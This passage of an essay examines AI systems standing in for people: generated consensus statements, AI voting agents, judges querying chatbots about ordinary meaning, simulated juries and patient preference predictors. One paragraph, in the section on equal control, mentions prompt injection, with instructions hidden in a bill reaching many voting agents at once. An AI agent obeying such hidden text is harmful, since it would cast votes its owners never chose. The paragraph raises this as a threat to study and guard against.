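The proof assumes that the model predicts everyone's ratings perfectly and always finds the best statement. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, a follow-up with the same main title, allow for errors in both steps. The guarantee weakens gradually as the errors grow, so a group has to be larger, or more poorly served, before the procedure is certain to protect it. They also divide the space on the list in proportion to how many people hold each opinion. If nine people in ten hold one opinion and the tenth holds the opposite, statements of the majority's opinion should take up nine tenths of the words.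 Neither proof establishes how large a model's errors are, so somebody still has to measure them by asking people.

In a pilot on abortion policy, Fish and colleagues turned the views of 100 United States residents into five statements and showed them to 100 others. Of the second group, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than well represented. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, suspect that people would be choosier if more were at stake, and that people may approve of generated statements because they are vague. A list of statements only describes opinions, so a bad prediction makes the description worse but doesn't impose a law on anyone.

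### Predicting a vote and casting one

Suppose a model predicts with 95 percent confidence that Ana will vote for the tram line in a referendum. The prediction may well be right, but it isn't her vote. She can still change her mind in the polling booth or stay at home in protest. If she tells an agent to vote for her, that authorisation makes its vote hers even if it votes differently from how she would have, just as giving a friend her proxy would make the friend's vote hers.

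Revel and Pénigaud object to letting AI make binding collective decisions, even if it tracks people's wishes closely. They argue that a group has no will apart from a procedure for finding it. In their example, four voters rank three candidates a, b, c, two rank them b, c, a, and one ranks them c, b, a. Candidate a has the most first places, but b wins under the Borda rule by 9 points to 8. Predicting all seven rankings perfectly would not settle whether a or b should win. They would therefore use AI summaries of opinion to suggest directions and leave decisions to people.

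They also argue that citizens must share control equally, and that voting makes this equality visible because everyone can see that each person has one vote. Differences in accuracy undermine equal control even if every citizen has one agent. An agent that votes correctly 85 percent of the time gives its owner's side an average net gain of 0.7 votes (0.85 minus 0.15), while one that is right 75 percent of the time gives only 0.5. In the tram example, opponents therefore had 40 percent more influence per person than supporters.

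Revel and Pénigaud also argue that citizens need to be able to challenge a decision and get an answer from someone responsible for it. A language model can produce a plausible reason for almost any vote, including one it cast by mistake, but it bears no responsibility for the vote or the reason. Revel and Pénigaud also fear that citizens would defer blindly to a system they believed was wiser than themselves.

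Much of this criticism targets systems in which a model turns many opinions into one conclusion. With AI representatives, officials could count yes and no votes, and anyone could check the total. The process by which each agent turns a person's views into a vote would be opaque. Voters could examine that process for their own agents, but the losing side couldn't check whether the winners' agents voted as the winners wanted.

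Lazar and Manuali also worry about this losing side. They argue that people with conflicting interests need a procedure that is fair, simple, secure, transparent and contestable, so that the losers have a reason to accept defeat. They add that "one cannot develop civic virtue by delegating politics to an AI agent". An agent trained on an initial survey also treats its owner's opinions as fixed, whereas people who argue with one another sometimes change their minds and come to understand their opponents. Repeated interviews could keep Ana's agent up to date, but they wouldn't bring her into contact with anyone who disagrees with her.

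### "People already delegate to politicians"

Citizens in every large democracy let other people vote on nearly all laws, and those representatives often serve them badly. Lazar and Manuali grant that an AI agent might follow its owner's preferences more faithfully than a politician does, and they think the experiment is worth running. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes an agent for every citizen that would vote on every bill. The owner would decide how much freedom to give it and when to step in, much as a client instructs a lawyer. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) points out that in companies, a few asset managers vote the shares of many mutual fund investors whose individual preferences they hardly know.

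This is a good answer to the objection that delegation is illegitimate in itself, and it also weakens the objection about civic virtue. Someone who votes every four years and ignores politics in between would probably be a more active citizen if they instructed an agent about particular bills, though someone who now attends public meetings might stop going.

The objection about accountability still applies. A member of parliament votes in public, has to defend the vote to opponents and can lose the seat. A citizen can dismiss their own AI agent, but other citizens can't question it, and no citizen can vote out the company that made it.

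Equal control also remains a problem, because many agents may share a supplier. Suppose one company's agents vote for 30 percent of citizens, and an update switches 5 percent of those agents' votes from no to yes. That moves 1.5 percent of all votes, enough to turn 49 percent support into 50.5. By contrast, someone who wants to bribe a parliament has to deal with many politicians separately. Gudiño-Rosero hopes that competition among suppliers will reduce the danger. The evidence from Habermolt is discouraging, because agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, wrote opinions as similar to one another as the site's own agents did.

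An outsider could also try to influence many agents at once through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions to a model inside ordinary text. Gudiño-Rosero studies this threat to AI systems that look for consensus. If every agent reads the same bill before voting, an instruction hidden in the bill might reach all of them.

### "People who abstain now count for nothing"

Elections and consultations can misrepresent the public badly when few people take part. In Aarau, a Swiss city with 14,310 eligible voters, 1,703 people voted in 2023 on how to spend part of the public budget, which Pournaras considers a significant number for such a process. For people who would not otherwise vote, an imperfect AI representative could be better than no vote.

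In a hypothetical group of 1,000 citizens, 600 support a proposal and 400 oppose it, but only 30 percent of the supporters vote, compared with 60 percent of the opponents. The proposal loses by 240 votes to 180. If agents vote for the 580 people who stayed at home, with the same 80 percent accuracy for both sides, they add 368 votes in favour and 212 against. The proposal then wins with 54.8 percent of the vote, which is much closer to the 60 percent of citizens who support it.

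The reply succeeds on accuracy in cases like this one, provided the errors fall evenly on both sides, but it doesn't address the objection about authorisation. Some people abstain because they trust better-informed neighbours to decide, and others boycott a vote they consider rigged. If an official sends an agent to vote for them, they can do neither. Their agents' votes could even help the vote reach a minimum turnout that the boycott was meant to keep it below.

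Officials could give agents only to abstainers who agree to have one. Each agent would then be authorised by the person it votes for, but most of the benefit may be lost, because people who don't vote may not set up an agent either. Fulay and colleagues report that when the asset manager Vanguard invited small investors to choose a policy for voting their shares, only 2 percent of those eligible signed up. Those investors had to pick from a short menu of policies, so a well-designed agent might attract more people. But it would probably first attract educated and politically interested people, whose opinions already count for more.

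### "Consent and revocation can be built in"

Fulay and colleagues consider it fundamental that people can authorise a representative and hold it accountable, and Lavi would let owners take back control of their agents at any time. If Ana chose her agent, can see how it plans to vote and can overrule it in time, the agent no longer takes her vote away. This answers the objection about authorisation and, for Ana herself, much of the objection about contestability.

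It meets them only if people use these powers, and the 8 users out of 91 suggest that many may not. Habermolt lets users revise an opinion at any time because its debates can stay open indefinitely, but a correction made after a referendum closes has no effect. Agents should therefore announce their intended votes well before the deadline, and an authorisation should expire unless the owner renews it. Low and colleagues also suggest asking users who make a correction whether the agent got them wrong or they have changed their minds, which would help measure how often agents misrepresent people.

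Revocation works less well if the agent is supposed to know better than its owner. Fulay and colleagues suggest that future agents could predict how investors would vote if they had the time and knowledge to study each proposal. This would partly answer the complaint that agents treat opinions as fixed. But if Ana's agent votes against the tram line because it predicts a better-informed Ana would, she can't prove it wrong by saying that she supports the tram. There is also no real vote by a better-informed Ana to check the prediction against.

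Consent also can't settle what citizens owe one another. Ana may accept a 25 percent risk that her agent misreads her, but a misreading also weakens the votes of everyone on her side, and they never agreed to that risk. Her consent gives her opponents no reason to accept defeat by votes that perhaps nobody looked at. Consent doesn't restore the lost exchange of views either, since people can authorise and supervise their agents perfectly without ever hearing from the other side.

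A stricter rule would let agents recommend a vote but count it only if the owner confirms it, and treat silence as abstention. Every vote cast would then be a person's choice, although many owners might just accept the recommendation, as annotators tend to do when they see a model's suggested label. The rule suits a referendum better than a food charity, where nobody wants to confirm 100 deliveries a day and a dispatcher can correct a bad recommendation. It would also lose much of the advantage that Low and colleagues sought, because people could take part in only as many decisions as they had time to confirm.

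## Courts that ask a model what ordinary people think

An AI representative represents one identified person, but judges often need to know what ordinary people in general think. Under the ordinary-meaning rule, a court reads a statute or contract as ordinary speakers of the language would understand it. One reason for the rule is that people have to follow laws and contracts, usually without a lawyer. Supporters also hope it stops judges from reading their own preferences into a text. In negligence cases, the court asks whether the defendant took as much care as a reasonable person would have, because no legislature could list every precaution for every situation.

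Judges mostly answer such questions using dictionaries and their own sense of the language, and rarely ask the public. At one hearing, US Chief Justice John Roberts suggested that the most useful method would probably be to poll 100 ordinary speakers of English. A model can estimate the result of such a poll in seconds, and in 2024 a federal appeals judge tried something close to that.

### The trampoline case

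James Snell installed an in-ground trampoline with a retaining wall and a decorative wooden edge. A child was hurt on it, and Snell's insurer, United Specialty, refused to cover the claim. Coverage seemed to depend on whether the work was "landscaping", which the policy didn't define. The trial court consulted dictionaries and decided that the work was not landscaping. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, also ruled for the insurer in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024), but for a different reason. Snell had stated in his application that he did no work on recreational or playground equipment, and Alabama law treats the application as part of the policy.

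Judge Kevin Newsom agreed, but wrote a separate opinion about the question the court no longer had to answer. Dictionaries hadn't settled it for him. Some definitions seemed to require plants or a decorative purpose, but he had thought of regrading his own yard as landscaping, even though it did nothing for the yard's looks. Photographs of the trampoline didn't look like landscaping to him, but he couldn't say why. One of his clerks then asked ChatGPT. According to its response, landscaping meant altering the visible features of land for aesthetic or practical purposes, and an in-ground trampoline could be part of it. According to Google's Bard, that depended on the definition.

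Newsom mainly argues that models can predict how ordinary people use words because they learn from an enormous range of everyday writing, from novels to comment threads. They are also cheap, whereas courts lack the time and money for regular surveys. And a judge who publishes the prompts and answers, as he did, reveals more than one who picks a dictionary definition without explaining the choice.

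He also discussed the objections that models invent facts, that lawyers might shop around for a helpful answer, and that people who write little online may not be represented. When he asked about "toboggan", ChatGPT described only a sled, though in parts of the United States the word also means a knitted cap. He recommended trying several models and wordings and reporting all the results. He thought it had probably been a mistake to ask about the trampoline itself, because a model should help with the general meaning of a word, alongside dictionaries, and the judge should apply that meaning to the facts.

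Newsom returned to the idea in *United States v. Deleon*, decided on September 5, 2024. Joseph Deleon had pointed a gun at a cashier during a robbery, and the sentencing guidelines called for a longer sentence if he had "physically restrained" the victim. The National Law Review reports that Newsom found this harder than the trampoline case because he had to interpret a phrase instead of a single word. According to The Decoder's *Ordinary chatbot answers could be an asset in court, judge suggests*, he asked three models ten times each what the phrase meant, and they consistently described physical force, applied through bodily contact or a device. These answers favoured Deleon, but Newsom voted to uphold the longer sentence because the court was bound by earlier rulings that he considered wrong. As in the trampoline case, the chatbots' answers did not change the outcome.

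In 2023 Lord Justice Birss of the Court of Appeal of England and Wales said that he had asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law and had put the summary in a judgment. A judge can check such a summary against the cases, but checking a claim about what ordinary people mean by "landscaping" requires asking them.

### The case for a better guess

In *Majoritarian Signals* (Hacohen and Elkin-Koren, 2026), two law professors defend such uses. They argue that many legal standards already rest on guesses about what most people do or think. Their examples include ordinary meaning, reasonable care, and trademark law, where a company can lose its rights to a brand name that the public has come to use for any product of that kind. Judges make these guesses with poor tools. Dictionaries go out of date, surveys may be unrepresentative, and expert witnesses may speculate. A model only has to add something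 useful to these tools.

A model's tendency to repeat the majority's patterns, which critics usually treat as a flaw, is an advantage when a court wants to know what ordinary people think. In an earlier experiment, Hacohen, Elkin-Koren and colleagues trained an image model on 10,000 pictures that each contained two or ten circles. The model could draw other numbers of circles but strongly favoured two and ten.

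However, how often people write something may not reflect how many of them believe it. Hacohen and Elkin-Koren cite a program that extracted facts from text and found people described as having eyes about 625 times as often as having a spleen. People seldom write down what everyone takes for granted. Newer models can use context to fill in some of what is missing, but much of what counts as reasonable care, such as the gestures drivers and pedestrians exchange at a crossing, may also go unwritten.

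Hacohen and Elkin-Koren therefore attach conditions, including that a court explain why the majority's view matters to the legal question. In a trademark case, the majority's view can settle whether a brand name has become an everyday word, because the answer depends on how people use the name. In a negligence case, it is only part of the answer, because a court can find it unreasonable to leave saws unguarded even if every factory in town does so.

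In a dispute about a 1964 statute, the estimate should reflect how people used the words in 1964. The additional training that makes chatbots helpful and inoffensive can also shift their answers away from common usage. Combining several models may reduce such errors. The other side needs a chance to challenge the estimate, so it should learn which model and prompts its opponent used, and be able to ask in cross-examination how many unfavourable answers the opponent discarded.

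The last condition rules out much of what Newsom did. He published his prompts in his opinions, which was too late for the parties to challenge them before the decision. In *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein criticise interpretation by chatbot, but they don't object in the same way when litigants submit a model's output, because it is then tested at trial. In August 2025 a committee of the federal judiciary published a draft rule that would hold machine-generated evidence to the same reliability standards as expert testimony. The draft concerns evidence that parties introduce, so it would not obviously cover a judge who consults a chatbot in private.

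### How well models match lay people

*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 138 hypothetical insurance disputes much like Snell's. More than 1,300 native English speakers in the United States had already judged whether the policyholders were covered, with about 30 answers per dispute. GPT-4's answers came closest to theirs. With the simplest yes-or-no wording, its answers accounted for 60 percent of the variation between disputes in how many people said "covered". With a cut-off that the researchers fitted to the human answers, it matched the majority in 83 percent of disputes, compared with 61 percent for always answering "covered".

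A model's answer could differ widely from what most people thought. In one dispute, a sculptor fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. Her insurance policy covers damage from a sudden flow of water. GPT-4's answer strongly favoured coverage, but only 17 percent of people favoured it.

Whether one error in six defeats the purpose of such a tool, as Purushothama and colleagues argue, depends on what would replace it. If people split 70 to 30 on every dispute, one person chosen at random would match the majority 70 percent of the time, and the majority of a random panel of five would match it about 84 percent of the time, roughly as often as GPT-4 did. A court also needs to know how often a judge with a dictionary would match the majority, which the experiment didn't measure.

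The models' sensitivity to wording is more worrying. The researchers put each dispute to each model in nine versions, for instance with "no or yes" in place of "yes or no". A model reached the same conclusion on all nine versions in only 9 of 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. Some versions were confusing, such as asking whether the model disagreed that the policyholder was not covered, and the researchers had no human answers to those versions for comparison. But even without the four most troublesome versions, the answers were unanimous only a third of the time. A lawyer could try different wordings until one favoured the client. The models were GPT-4 and open models with at most 70 billion parameters, all now old, so the error rates may not apply to current models.

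Other experiments are more favourable. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, repeated three studies of lay judgment with models in place of people, using nearly 10,000 simulated decisions about negligence, consent and contracts. Like the human participants, the models judged care more by what other people usually do than by the costs and benefits of a precaution, which textbooks treat as the main consideration. However, the original studies were already in print, so the models could have learned the results in training.

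*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared 26 models with 500 people on what counts as reasonable in legal situations. The models' answers differed measurably from people's but often stayed within the human range. The models leaned toward the government and corporations, and their answers were closest to those of white, male, older and more educated respondents. This lean matters more in court than random error of the same size because a dispute like Snell's always has a company on one side, so even a model that is right about most cases could cost policyholders money year after year.

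### Whether applying a legal term is a factual question

In their conference paper *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen (2025) grant for the sake of argument that a model could closely match public opinion. Better models would not address their objection, which is to what judges would do with the result.

The standard example is a sign that reads "No vehicles in the park". Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams asked a GPT model how many people would call various objects vehicles, and compared its answers with a survey of about 2,800 people. They considered the match good enough to inspire some confidence. Pruss and Allen reply that Engel and McAdams tried different prompts until the model reproduced a result they already had. Testing the prompt on words they had not used to choose it would answer much of this complaint.

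Pruss and Allen's deeper objection is that choosing the relevant context is a value judgment, which no data can make. Even if 95 percent of people call an ambulance a vehicle, whether an ambulance collecting an injured child breaks a ban on vehicles also depends on what the ban is for and which circumstances count. In 2020 the US Supreme Court considered whether a 1964 ban on discrimination because of sex protects gay employees. Justices who all claimed to follow the text's ordinary meaning reached opposite conclusions. Justice Alito argued in dissent that hardly anyone surveyed in 1964 would have read the ban as protecting gay employees. A model of opinion in 1964 might confirm this, but it couldn't show whether the expectations of 1964 should limit what the words require.

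To find ordinary meaning, courts ask how a hypothetical reasonable reader would understand the words, which is not quite what any actual person thinks. People don't seem to treat "reasonable" as "average". In the experiments in *How to make a reasonable person*, participants imagined a reasonable person by starting from the defendant and keeping the defendant's normal attributes, rather than picturing a typical member of the public.

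A judge could avoid the gap between what a word means and how the rule applies to a case by asking the model directly whether the ambulance broke the rule. But Pruss and Allen say this would hand the decision to the model. The US Constitution gives judges the job of deciding cases, and a judge who adopted a poll's verdict would fail at that job, just as one who flipped a coin would. The same objection applies to polling Roberts's 100 real speakers. For the same reason, they reject the claim that chatbots make interpretation more democratic. The people whose writing trained a model never voted on the statute, and the developers whose choices shape its answers hold no public office.

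This is a good argument against letting a model decide, but a weaker one against using it as evidence. If a legislature writes a law for the general public, a judge who finds out how the public understands the law's words is helping to carry out the legislature's choice. And Newsom's hunch about the photographs was no more democratic than ChatGPT's answer, though a judge has to give reasons that a higher court can reject. Pruss and Allen expect judges to use models as flawed evidence of what "vehicle" means, no more definitive than a dictionary. They object to asking a model whether the parent with the stroller broke the rule, a limit close to Newsom's.

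### What a jury is for

In many criminal and negligence cases, ordinary people already decide, as jurors. Whether a model could replace them depends on what a jury does.

A jury might be a way to measure community opinion. In a 1931 case about a cycling accident, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin defined proper care by the standards that guide "the great mass of mankind". If jurors are there to report those standards, twelve are too few to do it reliably. If 60 percent of a community would call a certain driver careless, only about two in three randomly chosen juries would begin with a majority who agreed. A poll of 1,000 people who had watched a recording of the trial would almost always find the majority's view, and an accurate model might find it for much less money.

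A jury might instead exercise the community's authority. The legal scholar Catharine Pierce Wells, whom Hacohen and Elkin-Koren cite, wrote that it is a mistake to think community norms exist apart from "their expression in community activity". If that is right, a town may have no settled view about how fast people should drive past a school in fog until twelve residents have to work one out. Even if a model could forecast their verdict, the town would not have judged the driver until they reached it.

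Trial procedure fits this second account better. Courts make jurors discuss the case, and in American trials for serious crimes they have to agree unanimously. Someone who only wanted to measure opinion would question them separately and average their answers. An acquittal is final even if every poll shows the public would have convicted, so ordinary people can refuse to punish someone the government wants to punish. A court that chose the model and wrote the prompt could remove that check, much as a moderator can choose the make-up of a predicted jury for online comments.

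The accuracy of juries still matters, since on Estlund's theory it is part of the reason their verdicts bind people. But much of what juries decide is a matter of fact, not opinion. If the dispute is whether the traffic light was red, a model of public opinion can at best estimate how many people would believe it was. A defendant could reasonably object to being convicted on such an estimate, even apart from the objection to judging a person by group statistics.

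Lawyers can still use simulated jurors to rehearse a case, since the real jury will correct the simulation's mistakes. Parties to a contract might agree to let a particular model settle what the contract's words mean, as companies now agree to use a private arbitrator. The model's answer would then bind them because they had agreed to use it. That reasoning is weaker for someone like Snell if the insurer writes the policy and picks the model.

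### A computer program as the judge's researcher

Kenya has a backlog of about 500,000 court cases, and its judicial authorities are open to new technology. *The Rule of Law or the Rule of Robots?* reports a survey experiment on whether Kenyans would accept judges who get legal research from a computer. The 2,246 participants were representative of the population by age, gender and region. Each read four short cases in which someone had violated the letter of a rule but not its purpose. In one, a man rides a motorcycle taxi into a shopping mall to stop a violent attack, despite a ban meant to protect shoppers from injury. In each case, the court convicts or acquits, guided by research from either "a legal researcher" or "a special computer program".

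Participants rated how much they agreed that the decision was legitimate, from 1 to 5. The average was 3.51 with the human researcher and 3.49 with the program, a difference that chance could easily explain. The data were about 25 times more likely if the source of the research made no difference than if it did. The ruling itself mattered more, with an average of 3.59 for rulings that followed the rule's purpose and 3.40 for those that followed its text. Participants favored the human researcher in only one case, about a ban on sleeping in a train station, and the preference was small.

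This is good evidence that many people don't mind a judge getting help from a computer. It is weaker evidence about chatbots, because "a special computer program" could be a search engine for old cases, and participants didn't know how often it made mistakes. They were also evaluating other people's trials. The researchers treat the answers as a guide to what the rule of law requires, since theorists often appeal to the ordinary concept of law. But people can accept a practice without knowing the objections to it, and nobody told the participants about any.

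In every version, a human court made the decision. The researchers acknowledge that a computer judge would raise further problems, because a program has no job or reputation to lose and nobody can hold it accountable for a bad ruling. They also cite earlier work that found people considered machine judges less legitimate than human ones in disputes about facts.

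## Predicting what an incapacitated patient would choose

Doctors can't ask an unconscious patient what they want, whereas a court could poll ordinary people on how they use a word. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) reports that about a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to decide when key medical decisions come up. Someone else then has to decide for them. An AI system that predicted the patient's wishes would replace or supplement that person's guess rather than the patient's own answer.

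*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) opens with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman who suffers a severe brain injury after a cardiac arrest. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

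### Substituted judgment

In many countries, relatives who decide for a patient must make the decision the patient would have made, even if they prefer another option or think it would be better. This rule is called substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides it into the factual question of what the patient would have decided in the present circumstances with the capacity to decide, and the moral claim that this decision is the right one. A predictor can help only with the factual question.

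Funer and Hempeler describe a widely accepted hierarchy in which substituted judgment is the second of three steps. Wishes that the patient expressed while competent, ideally in an advance directive (a document with instructions for future treatment), come first. Without such wishes, a surrogate, who decides on the patient's behalf, uses substituted judgment. If nobody knows enough about the patient's values for that, the surrogate follows the best-interests standard and chooses what would benefit the patient most.

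The factual question may have no definite answer. S may never have thought about artificial feeding, and her decision might have depended on how a doctor explained it. People who have thought about end-of-life care also change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 percent of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. A correct prediction of what S wanted last year could therefore be wrong about what she would choose now.

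### Similar people or the patient's own words

In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor. Researchers would ask a large sample of the public for their age, sex, religion and other traits, and which treatments they would want in various medical situations. They would then fit a statistical model relating traits to preferences. When a patient could no longer decide, the hospital would enter the patient's traits and get a probability for each option. If 90 percent of unmarried 34-year-old men with a college degree preferred one of two treatments, a simple version would estimate a 90 percent chance that a patient of that description would prefer it.

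Rid and Wendler suggested three ways to use the prediction. Doctors and relatives could discuss it along with everything else they know. It could be a weak default, which doctors follow unless the surrogate objects. Or it could be a strong default, which they follow unless there is a compelling reason to think it contradicts the patient's values.

Earp and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, later proposed a personalised version. Developers would fine-tune a large language model by training it further on a smaller set of texts by or about one patient, such as emails, blog posts, medical records and answers to questionnaires. The model would predict which treatment the patient would want, how the patient would want others to make the decision, and how strong those preferences are. The original predictor might estimate that most young women like S would refuse artificial feeding, while a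 model trained on S's own writing might predict that she would probably want it.

### How accurate relatives and models are

Researchers can't check a prediction with a patient who has lost capacity, so they test people who can still answer. Participants say what they would want in hypothetical situations, and a relative or a model tries to predict their answers. A 2006 systematic review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, covering 16 studies and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, found that surrogates were right about 68 percent of the time. Earp and colleagues describe surrogates as only slightly better than chance when it is unclear which treatment is medically best, which is when the patient's preference matters most.

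*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke et al., 2025) reports a test of the first predictor built with machine learning. The researchers used data on 1,811 people in Switzerland from a European survey of ageing to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used information that medical records are likely to contain, and a third added more detail about the person's preferences. The researchers repeatedly trained the models on four fifths of the participants and tested them on the rest. The best average accuracy was 70.6 percent, and all three models predicted the participants' choices more accurately than their partners did.

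The comparison with partners is more informative because partners and models predicted the same answers. The gap between 70.6 and 68 percent means little because the review covered many kinds of treatment, while the Swiss models predicted only one.

Whether any of these figures is good depends on the base rate, the share of people who give the most common answer. If half of the Swiss participants wanted resuscitation, 70.6 percent accuracy would mean the model had learned a lot about who wants it. If 70 percent did, the model would barely beat a rule that always predicted yes. The same is true of surrogates' accuracy. In 2000, Smucker and colleagues found that predicting the most common preference for elderly patients was as accurate as asking the surrogates those patients had chosen.

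#### Two predictors with the same accuracy

Suppose 700 of 1,000 patients would want resuscitation and 300 would not. A rule that always predicts yes is right for the 700 and wrong for the 300. A model that is right for 70 percent of each group is also right for 700 patients (490 plus 210).

| | Always predict yes | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 700 | 700 |
| Patients who want resuscitation but would not get it | 0 | 210 |
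| Patients who would get resuscitation against their wishes | 300 | 90 |

The rule and the model are both 70 percent accurate, but the rule can't identify any patient who would refuse. Like a label that always follows the majority, it is wrong about the same minority every time. The model spares 210 patients an unwanted resuscitation, but it also denies resuscitation to 210 patients who want it. Whether the rule or the model is better depends on which mistake is worse, and the accuracy figure doesn't show that because it counts both mistakes equally.

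A predictor that gives probabilities is more useful than one that gives only a yes or no, because doctors can consider how bad each mistake would be. If wrongly withholding resuscitation is twice as bad as wrongly attempting it, they should withhold it only when the probability that the patient would want it is below one third. But patients disagree about which mistake is worse, so using the same threshold for everyone would be another guess about each patient's values.

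#### What the answers in the data measure

Developers also have to decide whether the model should predict the resuscitation order in a patient's file, the patient's own wish, or the decision that patient and doctor would have reached together. These can differ, especially if the patient's wish rests on a mistake. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023), in *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*, found that older people in Switzerland who overestimated the chance of surviving resuscitation were more likely to want it. A model trained on such answers could predict them well and still be wrong about what a patient would choose after a doctor had explained the actual chance of survival.

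Healthy people's answers may also mislead in the opposite direction. One doctor in a German survey warned of discrimination against people with disabilities, because many healthy people can't imagine living with a disability, while disabled people often report a good quality of life and want full treatment. A predictor trained mostly on healthy people could underestimate how many patients would want to keep living with a new disability. Researchers could check this by also testing the predictor on people who already have a disability.

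### Group statistics as evidence about one patient

Some critics think that even an accurate prediction from group data is the wrong kind of reason for a decision about one person. Sharadin (2018), in *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, compares the predictor with a well-known legal puzzle. A blue bus hits Jane's car in a town where one company runs 99 percent of the blue buses and another runs the rest. A somewhat reliable witness says the bus belonged to the smaller company. Jane only has to show that her claim against the larger company is more likely true than not, and the statistics seem to show this despite the witness. Yet most American courts would not rule for her on naked statistical evidence, meaning statistics about a group with no evidence about the particular case.

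In the medical version of Sharadin's example, a hospital overrides a patient's advance directive, which refuses extensive palliative care in exactly the situation that has arisen. The hospital provides the care anyway, because 99.94 percent of people with the same traits prefer it and the ethics board thinks the patient was probably mistaken about their own preference. Nobody has proposed using a predictor to override a directive. Sharadin asks what the patient could complain about, given that the hospital's choice is more likely to match what the patient really wants.

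One possible complaint is that predicting a patient's preferences from age, sex and education treats them as a product of those traits, and so ignores the patient's ability to form preferences for reasons. Sharadin is more inclined to think that this complaint rests on a misunderstanding. A dinner guest might bring wine because the host listens to National Public Radio, whose listeners tend to prefer wine to ale. The host may feel insulted, but the guest need not believe that the radio determines the host's taste. Sharadin concludes only that anyone who thinks naked statistics are a serious problem in court should also worry about them in hospitals.

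In the example of the overridden directive, the hospital's main fault is that it set aside a decision the patient had already made. The patient would have much the same complaint if the hospital had ignored the directive because a sister said the patient had changed their mind, even though her report is evidence about the individual rather than a group. So the example doesn't show that the predictor's use of statistics is objectionable when the patient made no decision.

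Defenders of the predictor reply that it doesn't assume that group membership causes or determines anyone's choice. Being born in the Midwest may help predict that a patient would refuse aggressive treatment without causing the refusal. The statistics also don't have to be the only evidence, because relatives can point out how the patient differs from similar people, unless the hospital follows the prediction over their objections. Finally, statistics in court have to overcome a presumption that the defendant is not liable. Many medical decisions have no such default, such as whether to put a patient with moderate Alzheimer's disease and pneumonia on a ventilator.

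This last argument doesn't work for resuscitation, the one decision that Starke and colleagues' models predicted. Hospitals generally attempt resuscitation unless there is clear reason to think the patient opposed it. A prediction that a patient would refuse goes against this default, so it should need stronger support than a prediction that the patient would accept.

The philosopher Stephen John raises the related objection that a decision should rest on reasons the patient would endorse. A lifelong observant Catholic might want her religion to count but not her age, even if both help to predict her choice. Defenders answer that the predictor treats her age as evidence of what she wants, not as a reason for or against a treatment. They compare the predictor to a game show in which your spouse wins a million dollars by correctly guessing your treatment choices. You would want your spouse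 to use any clue that helped. But only the result matters to you in the game, while some patients also care how others decide for them.

Group statistics are easiest to defend for patients who have no relatives and left no instructions, because there may be no better evidence. But Sharadin (2019) points out in *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions* that developers still have to choose which facts to include and how much weight to give them, and several models may be equally reasonable. If one model puts the chance that a patient would want a ventilator at 55 percent and another puts it at 45, whoever chooses between them decides the treatment. Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* that predictors could be useful even if impersonal data were the wrong basis for substituted judgment. Doctors in intensive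 care often have to base decisions on the patient's best interests, and a prediction could inform those decisions.

### Whether a personalised predictor adds anything

The personalised version is meant to answer the objection to group statistics by using evidence about the patient. In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that this version fails whether or not the patient's messages and records contain relevant evidence.

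Suppose Alice is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. A month earlier, she wrote to a close friend that she could think of nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and dependent on a machine. Her family can read that message, so they don't need a fine-tuned model to predict her choice. They can also see that she wrote it recently, in a serious conversation, whereas fine-tuning discards such context.

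If Alice never wrote anything relevant, the model still gives an answer based on patterns from its general training, which makes the answer a group statistic. Her family may not realise this, especially if the model imitates her way of writing. The answer can also mislead them when the evidence is mixed. Alice may have repeated her church's teaching that withdrawing life support is a sin for most of her life, and only lately told a friend that she had doubts. A fine-tuned model will tend to repeat the view she expressed most often.

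Marchegiani would instead use AI to search the patient's messages and records and show the family the relevant passages word for word, with dates and sources. This exposes more of the private lives of the patient and the people they wrote to than a prediction does. It also leaves the family to weigh conflicting passages, which Marchegiani considers an advantage because a single answer would create false certainty.

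A month before Marchegiani's paper came out, the tool's proposers had replied to earlier critics who raised similar worries. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) treat the reliance on general training as a technical problem, because developers can adjust how strongly the patient's own texts change the model. They also argue that the model should be compared with relatives, who are often wrong and work from memory, and that its predictions could come with reasons, such as an old email in which the patient wrote that he would never want to live as a friend's father did after a stroke.

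Such reasons help only if they are genuine, and Marchegiani says there is currently no reliable way to trace a fine-tuned model's answer to a particular message. A system that also searched the original messages could give the family quotations to check, but it would then do much of what Marchegiani's search tool does.

The dilemma is a good objection to the claim that the personalised tool always rests on the patient's own values, but a weaker objection to the tool's accuracy. A patient's records may contain hundreds of weak clues, such as missed appointments, attitudes to risk and remarks about a grandmother's last years, none of which would persuade a family by itself. A model might combine them better than relatives could. Earp and colleagues point to the interview-based AI agents, which reproduced people's answers about 85 percent as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks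 later, so the agents' raw accuracy was below 85 percent. The agents were also given the full interview when they answered, and Marchegiani expects a fine-tuned model to do worse.

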